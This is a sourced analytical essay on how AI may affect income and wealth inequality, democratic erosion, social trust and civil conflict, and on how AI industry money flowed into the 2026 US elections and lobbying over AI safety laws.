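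US hiring data fits this worry but does not establish it. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute published the labour-market report *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* together with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers had never been hired, so they did not show up as layoffs.

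The report also found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy the share hardly changed. This is better evidence about AI than the total number of missing jobs, because a general slowdown should have affected other industries as well. But the difference is small, and these industries may differ in other ways, such as how much they over-hired during the pandemic.

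According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), employment in finance, information and business services peaked in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. These industries had added an average of 49,000 jobs a month over the previous decade, and have since lost 19,000 a month. Few companies could have reorganised around AI that quickly, so something other than AI probably started the decline.

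The report names two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic over-hiring. The reversal alone does not fully explain the shortfall, because it should have returned employment to its earlier trend, and employment is now well below that. However, the trend may be a poor guide, because white-collar jobs might have grown more slowly after 2019 even without a pandemic or AI.

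The productivity evidence is mixed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that output in these white-collar industries kept growing as employment shrank, as we would expect if AI were doing some of the work. But economists at RBC, a Canadian bank, argue that a real transformation should raise productivity across the economy by more than 3% a year, as computers and the internet did. Their latest figure was an annual rate of 0.8%, and they thought it was too early to blame AI for the slump in entry-level hiring.

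AI can also lead to layoffs even when it does none of the workers' tasks. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, reports that some employers seem to have cut staff to fund AI investments. It found some evidence that AI reduces demand for young white-collar workers, but no general collapse in employment.

If AI is closing off junior jobs, young graduates have the most to lose. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that about 73% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, managerial, financial or office roles, compared with 29% of people that age without degrees. Losses in those roles could narrow the pay gap between graduates and everyone else. But unlike the well-paid workers in the IMF model, most young graduates own few shares that could make up for lost wages. AI could therefore make wages more equal between occupations while widening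 the wealth gap between older professionals who own assets and younger ones who cannot start a career.

### Labour's share was already falling

Labour's share of American income is at a record low. The official figure is 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A Commerce Department measure, which divides workers' pay by a broader total, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

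Most of the decline in labour's share of income came before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labour's share of business income at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. By that measure, at least nine of the roughly 13 points lost since 1960 were lost before ChatGPT's release. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001 in a speech reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026).

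The latest figure for labour's share is 1.2 points below its usual range since 2010. If AI had caused that entire drop, the top tenth's share of income in the earlier example would rise by only about half a point. AI's contribution could be smaller, because profits rise and fall for many reasons, or larger, if labour's share would otherwise have recovered.

The labour share provides little evidence that AI has transferred a large amount of income to owners so far. Workers' share was already unusually low when AI arrived, and a further fall of ten points would be much larger than any fall AI could plausibly have caused yet.

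### Fortunes from the AI boom

The evidence about wealth is stronger. The richest 1% of American households owned 31.7% of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve data in CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*. That was the highest share since the data began in 1989. The top 1% held $55 trillion, roughly as much as the bottom 90%.

Concentration has increased even more at the very top. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reports that the richest 0.1% own 15.7% of American wealth, up from 7.1% in the late 1970s. It also cites economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman's estimate that this group's wealth has grown more than 13-fold in 50 years. Company shares, funds and private businesses make up 72% of what these households own, so a rise in share prices benefits them far more than a rise in house prices. Saez and Zucman (2026) say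 in a letter supporting a proposed tax on billionaires that American billionaires' wealth has more than doubled since 2019.

The AI boom began around 2023, so it cannot explain half a century of growth in wealth concentration. Its effect is easiest to separate from the longer trend in California, where so many AI fortunes are. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports that the state's billionaires own more than $2 trillion, and it attributes the 144% growth in their wealth from 2023 to 2025 to the AI boom. Since 1982, the wealth of this group, the richest 0.0002% of households, has grown 38-fold after inflation, while average family income has about doubled.

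The wealth of California's billionaires grew 38-fold in 44 years, or almost 9% a year. At that rate, it would have grown by about 18% in the two years of the AI boom, or somewhat more with inflation, but it grew by 144%. The boom therefore seems to account for most of the growth in those two years and for more than half of the billionaires' current wealth. But their wealth had already grown about 15-fold before the boom, so AI accelerated an existing trend. The comparison is rough, partly because share prices had fallen sharply in 2022, which makes the later rise look larger.

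Saez describes the stock market boom as the main cause of the recent rise in the top 1%'s national share, according to CT Mirror (2026), a Connecticut news site. The same article quotes Thomas Piketty, a French economist known for his work on the history of inequality, as telling the news service Stateline by email that the concentration of wealth is "all due to policies". Both could be right, since share prices determine how much the rich gain in a given year and taxes affect how much they keep.

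Gains from rising share prices can disappear. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, above the 27% reached in early 2000, when the internet boom peaked. If investors are overestimating AI profits, a crash would reduce measured wealth inequality. But ordinary workers might also lose their jobs, so they would not necessarily be better off.

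Share listings in 2026 showed how few people own the leading companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each in record IPO* (2026) estimated that the seven founders were worth about $20 billion each, or $140 billion together, at the offer price of $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees' shares and options were worth more than $270 billion at the end of the first day. The company had about 5,300 employees, and one estimate suggests that nearly all of them became millionaires and that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each.

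These fortunes are enormous for individuals but small compared with the country's total wealth. American households own about $174 trillion, judging by the Federal Reserve figures, so $270 billion is less than 0.2% of the total. A few thousand new multimillionaires barely change the top 1%'s share, although a few very rich people may still gain political influence. Some of this wealth also existed before the listing, since private investors had already valued the company highly.

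A listing also lets more people share in later gains, though people with no pension or savings get nothing. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, notes that index funds, including those in American workplace pension plans, could soon hold the company's shares. But employees' options let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, so most of the increase to $83 had gone to insiders and private investors before the public could buy.

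### What if machines could do all the work?

The strongest argument that AI will concentrate wealth builds on Piketty's claim in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will be right once AI and robots can replace human labour completely.

The argument depends on how far returns fall as capital accumulates. Suppose 100 machines earn $10 each, or $1,000 in total, and their owners build 100 more. If the machines need human operators and there aren't enough, the return might fall to $4 per machine. The owners would then earn only $800 in total, while workers' wages would rise because operators are scarce. If the machines can run themselves, the return might fall only to $9 per machine, and the owners would earn $1,800.

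Economists call capital and labour gross complements in the first case and gross substitutes in the second. Most evidence suggests that they have been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for this in the United States. This complementarity explains why capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though those countries have far more machines than they used to.

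Full automation would remove this limit, and capital's share of income could approach 100%. If everyone's wealth then earned the same return, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current US figure for wealth. The actual figure would probably be higher, because stocks are owned less equally than wealth in general. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

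Differences in returns would then compound. If two people start with the same wealth, and one earns 8% a year while the other earns 5%, the first will have about four times as much after 50 years. At present, new entrepreneurs, such as Anthropic's founders, sometimes become richer than people who inherited their fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI systems start the companies, because the profits will go to the systems' owners.

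The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds that the scenario combines many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Wear matters because owners must spend part of their share replacing equipment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 40 and owners get 60, but the owners spend 20 replacing worn-out chips. That leaves 80 units to consume or save, and workers receive half of them.

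A fall in labour's share of income also does not have to mean lower wages. If total income grew from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, workers' total pay would still rise from 60 to 100, leaving them better off than before but far poorer than the owners. It is a separate question whether social cohesion depends more on workers' gains or on the gap between them and the owners.

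The most important uncertainty is whether human labour will stop being necessary. If people remained essential for even a few valuable services, AI could make those services scarcer relative to everything else, and labour's share of income might rise. Trammell and Patel accept this and make no claim about when full automation will arrive. They also allow that AI could give small savers better access to private investments. Their argument depends on full automation, so present data cannot refute it, but the data does not yet show the change they predict.

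### Divergence between countries

Inequality between countries could grow for a related reason. For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Workers in poorer countries can become much more productive by using equipment and methods that other countries have already developed, and their low wages attract investment. Trammell and Patel, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that this advantage disappears if machines can do the same work anywhere.

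Income would then depend mainly on how much capital a country already has. Suppose a rich country has 20 times as much capital per person as a poor one, but only 10 times the income, because the poor country's workers also contribute. If labour stopped contributing to income, the gap would widen towards 20 to 1. Countries with resources that AI needs, such as cheap energy, might still catch up. The Gulf states already attract American data centres.

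Less extreme automation could have a similar effect. Rockall and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to automate where labour is cheap. This protects workers in poor countries from displacement, but those countries also gain less from higher productivity. Profits from any AI they buy would go largely to shareholders abroad.

AI could also help poor countries, by giving a rural clinic access to medical knowledge or a small company access to legal advice. The benefit would be largest where experts are scarcest, just as novices gained most from the customer-support assistant. But cheap expertise raises living standards without necessarily giving people any ownership, so a poor country could become healthier and more productive while its share of the world's wealth declined.

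## Does inequality weaken trust and democracy?

Democracies with very unequal incomes are more likely to have leaders who weaken the courts, the press and elections. The evidence that inequality makes people trust one another less is weaker, because the link between inequality and low trust found by comparing places can disappear when researchers follow the same places over time. Fear that AI will take jobs may also lower trust in democracy, whether or not inequality rises.

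### Democratic erosion

Democratic erosion, or backsliding, happens when an elected government gradually removes the checks on its own power. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, the political scientists Rau and Stokes (2024) looked for its causes in 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020. They counted a country as eroding if its government had become less accountable to voters and civil society and also to the courts and legislature. They measured this using experts' ratings of, for example, the independence of judges and the harassment of journalists. They identified 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, and these periods lasted nine years on average.

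Their simplest model predicts erosion from the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100:

*log-odds of erosion = −4.93 + 0.067 × Gini coefficient*

Each additional Gini point raises the odds that a country's democracy is eroding by about 7%, where the odds are the probability that it is eroding divided by the probability that it is not. Sweden, with a Gini coefficient of 26.4 in 2017, had a predicted risk of 4%. The predicted risk was 8.4% for the United States, with a coefficient of 38.4, and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

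These figures are the chance that a country is in a period of erosion in a given year. The chance that a new period begins in a given year is much lower, roughly 1 in 84, since the data has 23 periods of erosion across 1,922 country-years (one for each country in each year).

Inequality predicted democratic erosion better than national income did. Moving a typical country from the middle of the inequality ranking to the top quarter raised its predicted risk more than twice as much as moving it from the middle of the income ranking to the bottom quarter. Old democracies were no safer from erosion than young ones, although age had protected democracies well against military coups.

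Rau and Stokes think inequality erodes democracy partly through polarisation. People who feel left behind resent elites, migrants or minorities, and ambitious leaders encourage the resentment. Voters who despise the other party will tolerate more from their own. Many also lose confidence in courts and legislatures, so a leader can claim that little is lost by attacking them. But polarisation does not account for the whole link between inequality and erosion. Given one country-year with erosion and one without, a model that uses only polarisation and the year identifies the one with erosion 83% of the time. Adding the Gini coefficient raises this to 88%.

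### Is inequality the cause?

Unequal countries differ from more equal ones in many ways, any of which might explain why their democracies erode. Rau and Stokes therefore also compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as its geography or colonial history. Inequality still predicted erosion. However, a country where democracy never eroded normally adds no information to this kind of model, so the test probably depends on the 22 countries where it did. The test also cannot rule out causes that change over time, such as a financial crisis, which could make incomes less equal and voters angrier in the same decade.

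Rau and Stokes think democratic erosion is unlikely to cause inequality. Some leaders who weakened democracy, including Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, also reduced inequality. Such cases would make the link between inequality and erosion look weaker than it is.

Even if the whole association is causal, a moderate rise in inequality would have a modest effect. If AI raised the American Gini coefficient by two points, the predicted risk of erosion would rise from 8.4% to about 9.5%. The formula can't reliably predict the effect of the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe, because that would make incomes more unequal than in any democracy in the data.

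Democratic erosion also differs from a loss of institutional capacity. A president who ignores the courts may act faster in an emergency, but nobody can then stop a reckless decision. The finding fits Bales's route to lasting dictatorship better than it fits the claim that unequal countries respond badly to disasters.

### Income and wealth

Most of this research measures income, while the argument about AI mainly concerns wealth. Schechtl (2025) considers this one reason why research on inequality and democratic erosion remains inconclusive. Another is that most researchers compare whole countries, which have very different political systems.

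Rau and Stokes found that democracies were more likely to erode if the richest 1% or 10% owned a larger share of wealth, and less likely if the poorer half owned more. The wealth share of the richest 1% predicted erosion best of all their measures, though only by a small margin.

This gives the argument some support, but countries with unequal wealth usually have unequal incomes too. The data is therefore of little use for judging the case that Rockall and colleagues modelled, in which AI makes wages more equal but wealth less equal. It also doesn't show how voters react when a share-price boom creates billionaires and leaves everyone else's income unchanged.

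### Trust between people

The epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued in *The Spirit Level* that unequal societies have less trust, worse health and more violence. The book is still influential. Karen Rowlingson, a professor of social policy, cites it for all three claims in the Fairness Foundation's *The greatest of all plagues*.

In *Does inequality erode social trust?* (2013), Malcolm Fairbrother and Isaac Martin tested whether inequality reduces trust in the United States. People in more unequal states trusted others less, but states where inequality had risen most since 1980 had not lost more trust than other states. Among counties, they found no clear relationship between inequality and trust, or between changes in the two.

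The two methods can give different results. Suppose country A has a Gini coefficient of 25 and 60% of its people say that most others can be trusted, while country B has a coefficient of 40 and 30% say so. Comparing the countries suggests that each additional Gini point lowers trust by two percentage points. But if A's coefficient then rises to 30 and its level of trust stays the same, following A over time suggests that inequality has no effect on trust.

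A long history of honest government might explain the difference between A and B, because it makes people trusting and helps the state tax and redistribute. Trust could also cause equality, because people who trust strangers may be more willing to pay for benefits for strangers.

Studies that follow places over time also have weaknesses. If people decide in their youth how far to trust others, a rise in inequality might take a generation to have its full effect. Inequality also tends to change slowly, so errors in measuring it can hide the effect of a small real change. And people may care about fortunes far away. A voter in Ohio hears about the same Californian billionaires as a voter in Texas, so comparing the two states would not reveal any effect those billionaires had on trust. The largest AI fortunes belong to a few people in a few places but make news everywhere, so such comparisons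 could miss any effect they have too.

Trust in national institutions has fallen in Europe since the pandemic, according to surveys cited in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026). Generative AI spread in the same years, but so did inflation and war, and we can't separate their effects using the surveys alone.

### Does inequality make people unhappy?

One way inequality might damage trust is by making people anxious and miserable, so that they turn against one another. Nicolas Sommet, a social psychologist at the University of Lausanne, believed this after reading *The Spirit Level*, but changed his mind when he looked at the data.

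Sommet and four colleagues combined 168 studies of more than 11 million people for a meta-analysis in *Nature*. According to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), they found the average effect of inequality on well-being and mental health was equivalent to zero. This is a stronger result than failing to detect an effect, because in an equivalence test researchers choose the smallest effect they would consider important and check whether the data rules out an effect that large.

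The team also tried 1,536 alternative models and repeated the analysis with a worldwide survey of up to 2 million people. They asked other researchers for unpublished results, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. They judged about 80% of the existing studies to be at high risk of bias, often because the samples were small or important controls were missing.

In an earlier American study, *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, Sommet and Elliot (2022) also found that inequality had effects on happiness and health equivalent to zero. They matched the inequality of roughly 1,000 county samples with answers from more than 13,000 people, and used three surveys in which the same people were interviewed repeatedly.

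The zero is an average of results that varied. In the meta-analysis, inequality was linked to worse well-being when inflation was high and to slightly better well-being when prices were stable. It was also linked to worse mental health among people on low incomes. If AI raised inequality while prices were rising or many people were losing their wages, the average might understate the harm.

Perceived inequality may matter more than measured inequality. *Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that people's beliefs about inequality predicted well-being better than measured inequality did. However, unhappy people may notice inequality more, so these beliefs may not be what makes them unhappy.

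The meta-analysis did not test trust, voting, riots or democratic erosion, and someone who is content with life can still think that parliament serves the rich. But the meta-analysis does weaken the explanation that inequality harms trust and democracy by making people unhappy. It is also a reason to be careful with research on trust, much of which relies on similar comparisons between places.

### The dispute over extreme wealth

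Sommet concludes that governments should focus on reducing poverty and worry less about the gap between rich and poor. Some philosophers hold a more general version of this view, called sufficientarianism, in which all that matters is that everyone has enough.

A related view is that large fortunes are harmless if their owners earned them fairly. *The Economist* defended billionaires along these lines in June 2026, according to *Take a moment to feel the pain of the rich*, a critique of the article by the Oxford geographer Dorling (2026). The magazine sorted about 7,000 billionaires by how they had made their money and concluded that half of billionaires' wealth was now "reasonably fairly earned". Dorling explains that the article excluded industries such as mining and gambling, where success often depends on political access.

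Fourteen professors, including Pickett and the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, signed an open letter, *Yes, extreme wealth concentration is harmful* (2026), which the campaign group Share the World's Resources republished on 4 December. They accept that wealth helps people to live well up to a point, but argue that beyond some level its concentration harms society. They want governments to define an "extreme wealth line", a counterpart to the poverty line, and to monitor how much wealth lies above it. Burchardt, Robeyns and Vaughan (2025), two of whom signed the letter, had already explained in *Let's be clear* that such a line would be a social indicator and not a legal limit on fortunes.

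The letter and the sufficientarian view are partly about different harms. The professors' examples mostly concern rich people's spending on elections, which could damage democracy even if inequality had no effect on anyone's happiness. The Paris Manifesto's *Against the international oligarchy*, supported by more than 100 researchers, makes a similar case. According to the manifesto, the richest 0.0001% of households had wealth equal to 17% of the world's annual output in 2026, up from 3% in 1987.

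Rich people can use their money to influence politics however they earned it. An AI founder who never bribed anyone can spend as much on a campaign as an equally rich person who made a fortune through bribery. But people may resent a fortune less if they think its owner deserved it, so perceived fairness could still affect trust.

### Civil war

Researchers have found that the type of inequality matters for civil war, the most extreme failure of cohesion. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) examined civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and found that income inequality between individuals did little to predict where they began. Poverty, political instability, rough terrain and large populations were better predictors. Fearon and Laitin reasoned that many countries contain people with grievances, but that a rebellion can survive only where the state is too weak to suppress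 it.

Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch studied inequality between ethnic groups in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011). They combined maps of where groups live with estimates of economic output in each area. Groups that were much richer or much poorer than their country's average were more likely to fight the government. Poor groups may rebel over how they are treated, and rich groups may rebel because they want to stop sharing their income.

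Both findings can be true because the Gini coefficient does not depend on who belongs to which group. Suppose two ethnic groups have two members each, and the four people earn 1, 1, 3 and 3 units. Each group might have one richer and one poorer member, or one group might have both richer people. The Gini coefficient is 0.25 either way, but in the second case one group earns three times as much as the other. Members of the poorer group then share a grievance, and they may already have the leaders and loyalties to act on it.

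The effect of AI on the risk of civil war would therefore depend on who gains from it. If the profits go to a few thousand shareholders and leave every ethnic group about equally far behind, these studies give little reason to expect a war. The danger would be greater in a country where one region or group captured the income from data centres or minerals and another lost its jobs. Rich countries also have strong states, which Fearon and Laitin argue makes rebellion difficult. Neither study measured who owns assets, and neither provides much evidence about riots or other political violence on a smaller scale.

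### Automation and voting

Automation can change politics long before any violence breaks out. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021) that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. But AI mostly threatens office workers, who may respond differently from the factory workers whom robots mostly threatened.

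In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected AI to have mostly bad economic effects, such as fewer jobs and lower wages, while 33.5% expected it to complement workers' skills. The rest were sceptical or uncertain. The pessimists wanted governments to tax and regulate AI and to restrict immigration, perhaps because they saw immigrants as competitors for the remaining jobs. If so, anxiety about AI could turn into hostility towards immigrants.

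Other workers favour redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Among British workers who valued their jobs mainly for status or community, those who more strongly expected AI to replace them held more left-wing economic views. British workers with a more transactional attitude to work were keener to dismantle political institutions, but this was a general difference in outlook, not a measured effect of AI.

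AI has been slow to become a polarising issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

To test what would happen if politicians took up the issue, the researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition, and the pessimistic statement did not produce a surge of activism. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition,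 but only about 3% did.

The statements also brought opinions closer together, because people responded most to arguments against their existing view. This is evidence that a political fight over AI need not divide society. Battiston and colleagues warn instead that if most voters want action and no party offers it, people may feel unrepresented and stop participating.

That survey is two years old, and a single short statement is a weak substitute for losing a job. In a related study that Battiston and colleagues cite, automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. One possible reason is that people can easily blame offshoring on the company that moved the work abroad, while they disagree about what AI will do. Experts disagree too. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models of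 which occupations are vulnerable to AI and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

### Fear of replacement and trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI and trust. The researchers first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in political debate about technology, even after the researchers allowed for differences in politics, background and attitudes to technology.

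Dissatisfied people might be gloomier about everything, including AI. To test this, the researchers ran experiments with representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others read about one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI.

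The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the difference between the groups must come from what they read. But the experiments compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, so the hopeful text may have caused part of the difference by raising trust. The participants also answered soon after reading, and such effects often fade. People who report less trust may still obey a quarantine or accept an election result.

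The damage to trust in this case does not depend on inequality. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) notes that the effects appeared even though AI's impact on jobs had so far been limited. AI could therefore weaken trust through fear alone, and exaggerated predictions of job losses could cause some of the harm people expect from actual losses.

Granulo suggests that leaders could counteract this by explaining that democratic decisions can shape the effects of AI. That might work if governments then make such decisions. If they offer reassurance and the jobs disappear anyway, people will have more reason to distrust them.

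## Can AI fortunes shape the rules meant to prevent AI disasters?

Wealth could raise the risk of catastrophe even if public trust stayed as it is. People who grow rich from AI could use their money to weaken or delay rules on dangerous AI systems, and a system that a stricter rule would have stopped could then cause a disaster. This route has fewer steps than the one through trust and institutions, so fewer things have to go wrong. AI companies and investors spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, but their money went to both sides of the argument about regulation, and there is no good evidence so far that it changed a safety rule.

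### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the money went through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

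Super PACs must report their income and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future's FEC (2026) filing for January to March shows that it received $25.2 million, paid out $13.4 million and had $51.1 million left. Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the group had raised by the end of March. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

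In April, the network itself announced a much larger total of more than $140 million, including money raised by its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First's funding is also partly hidden. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, reports that Anthropic is Public First's main funder and that critics suspect the company of promoting rules that would help its own business. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given a nonprofit in the network millions of dollars on condition that none of it goes to elections. Such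 a gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it lets the nonprofit spend other donors' money on elections.

By 11 November, groups that favour lighter regulation had spent $36.0 million on candidates, and groups that favour stronger regulation had spent $26.8 million, or 43% of the combined total, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which adds up FEC filings. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 seats. The totals differ partly because trackers include different groups.

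These sums are small relative to the donors' wealth. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, puts donations from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic's employees alone held in shares and options after the company's first day of trading. If donors came to believe their donations were effective, they could afford to give far more.

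### What happened in the races

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he lost.

Bores's defeat did little to advance lighter regulation. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had no large AI donor and promised to pursue the same AI rules. The AI advertisements may not have decided the race, since Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had won Bores supporters.

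The table shows this race and some of the closest contests in November, using Sataua's figures for the whole election cycle.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Bores, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham, by groups that want lighter rules or more data centres | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz by Leading the Future, $0.86m for Scott Singer by Public First | Moskowitz won |
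| Montana 1st | $0.59m for Aaron Flint by Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.27m for Pete Ricketts by Public First | Ricketts won |

AI money had looked more successful in the spring. Candidates backed by AI groups won five of the six early primaries for which Transformer lists a result. But Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and then mostly supported candidates in safe seats.

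A super PAC's win rate is misleading when many of its candidates were likely to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

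Leading the Future's record has the same weakness. PaidForPolitics calculates in its *Scorecard* that 69% of the general-election money for lighter regulation backed winners, compared with 44% of all outside money. But the 69% leaves out Building the Future, a group that promotes data centres and spent $2.5 million on Graham in South Carolina. Including it would lower the figure to about 50%.

Much larger sums also failed. Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI company, spent about $450 million over the election cycle, according to a forecaster quoted in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026). More than $200 million of it went to help Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, which Paxton lost by about ten points. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

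The money could still have more effect than election results show. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill. White similarly thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress comes from fear, and that its losses in November reduced that power.

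### Does wealth buy policy?

The best-known evidence that wealth influences policy comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four-fifths did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect.

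Critics question how much this proves. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) points out that the statistical model explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. A defender of the original result can reply that people have no real influence if they get what they want only when richer people want it too.

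The study by Gilens and Page is also a poor guide to AI billionaires. It defined "affluent" as the 90th percentile of income, about $146,000 in 2012, and it measured opinions, not donations. The owners of AI companies also don't all agree about regulation. If rich donors disagree, their donations partly offset each other, though both sides may still ignore options that neither likes. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI could oppose each other on state safety laws while neither paid anyone to argue for public ownership of AI.

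### Influence outside elections

Lobbyists can ask for a narrower definition or a smaller fine in a bill that few voters will read, without needing to change who wins elections. Donations seem to help them get meetings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an activist group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly varied whether the request described attendees as donors or just as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for donors. The experiment did not test whether those meetings changed any policy.

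New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to establish whether AI fortunes shape AI safety rules. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign that December lowered the limits to $1 million and $3 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, but Hochul also wanted it to match California's law, so either or both could explain the smaller fines.

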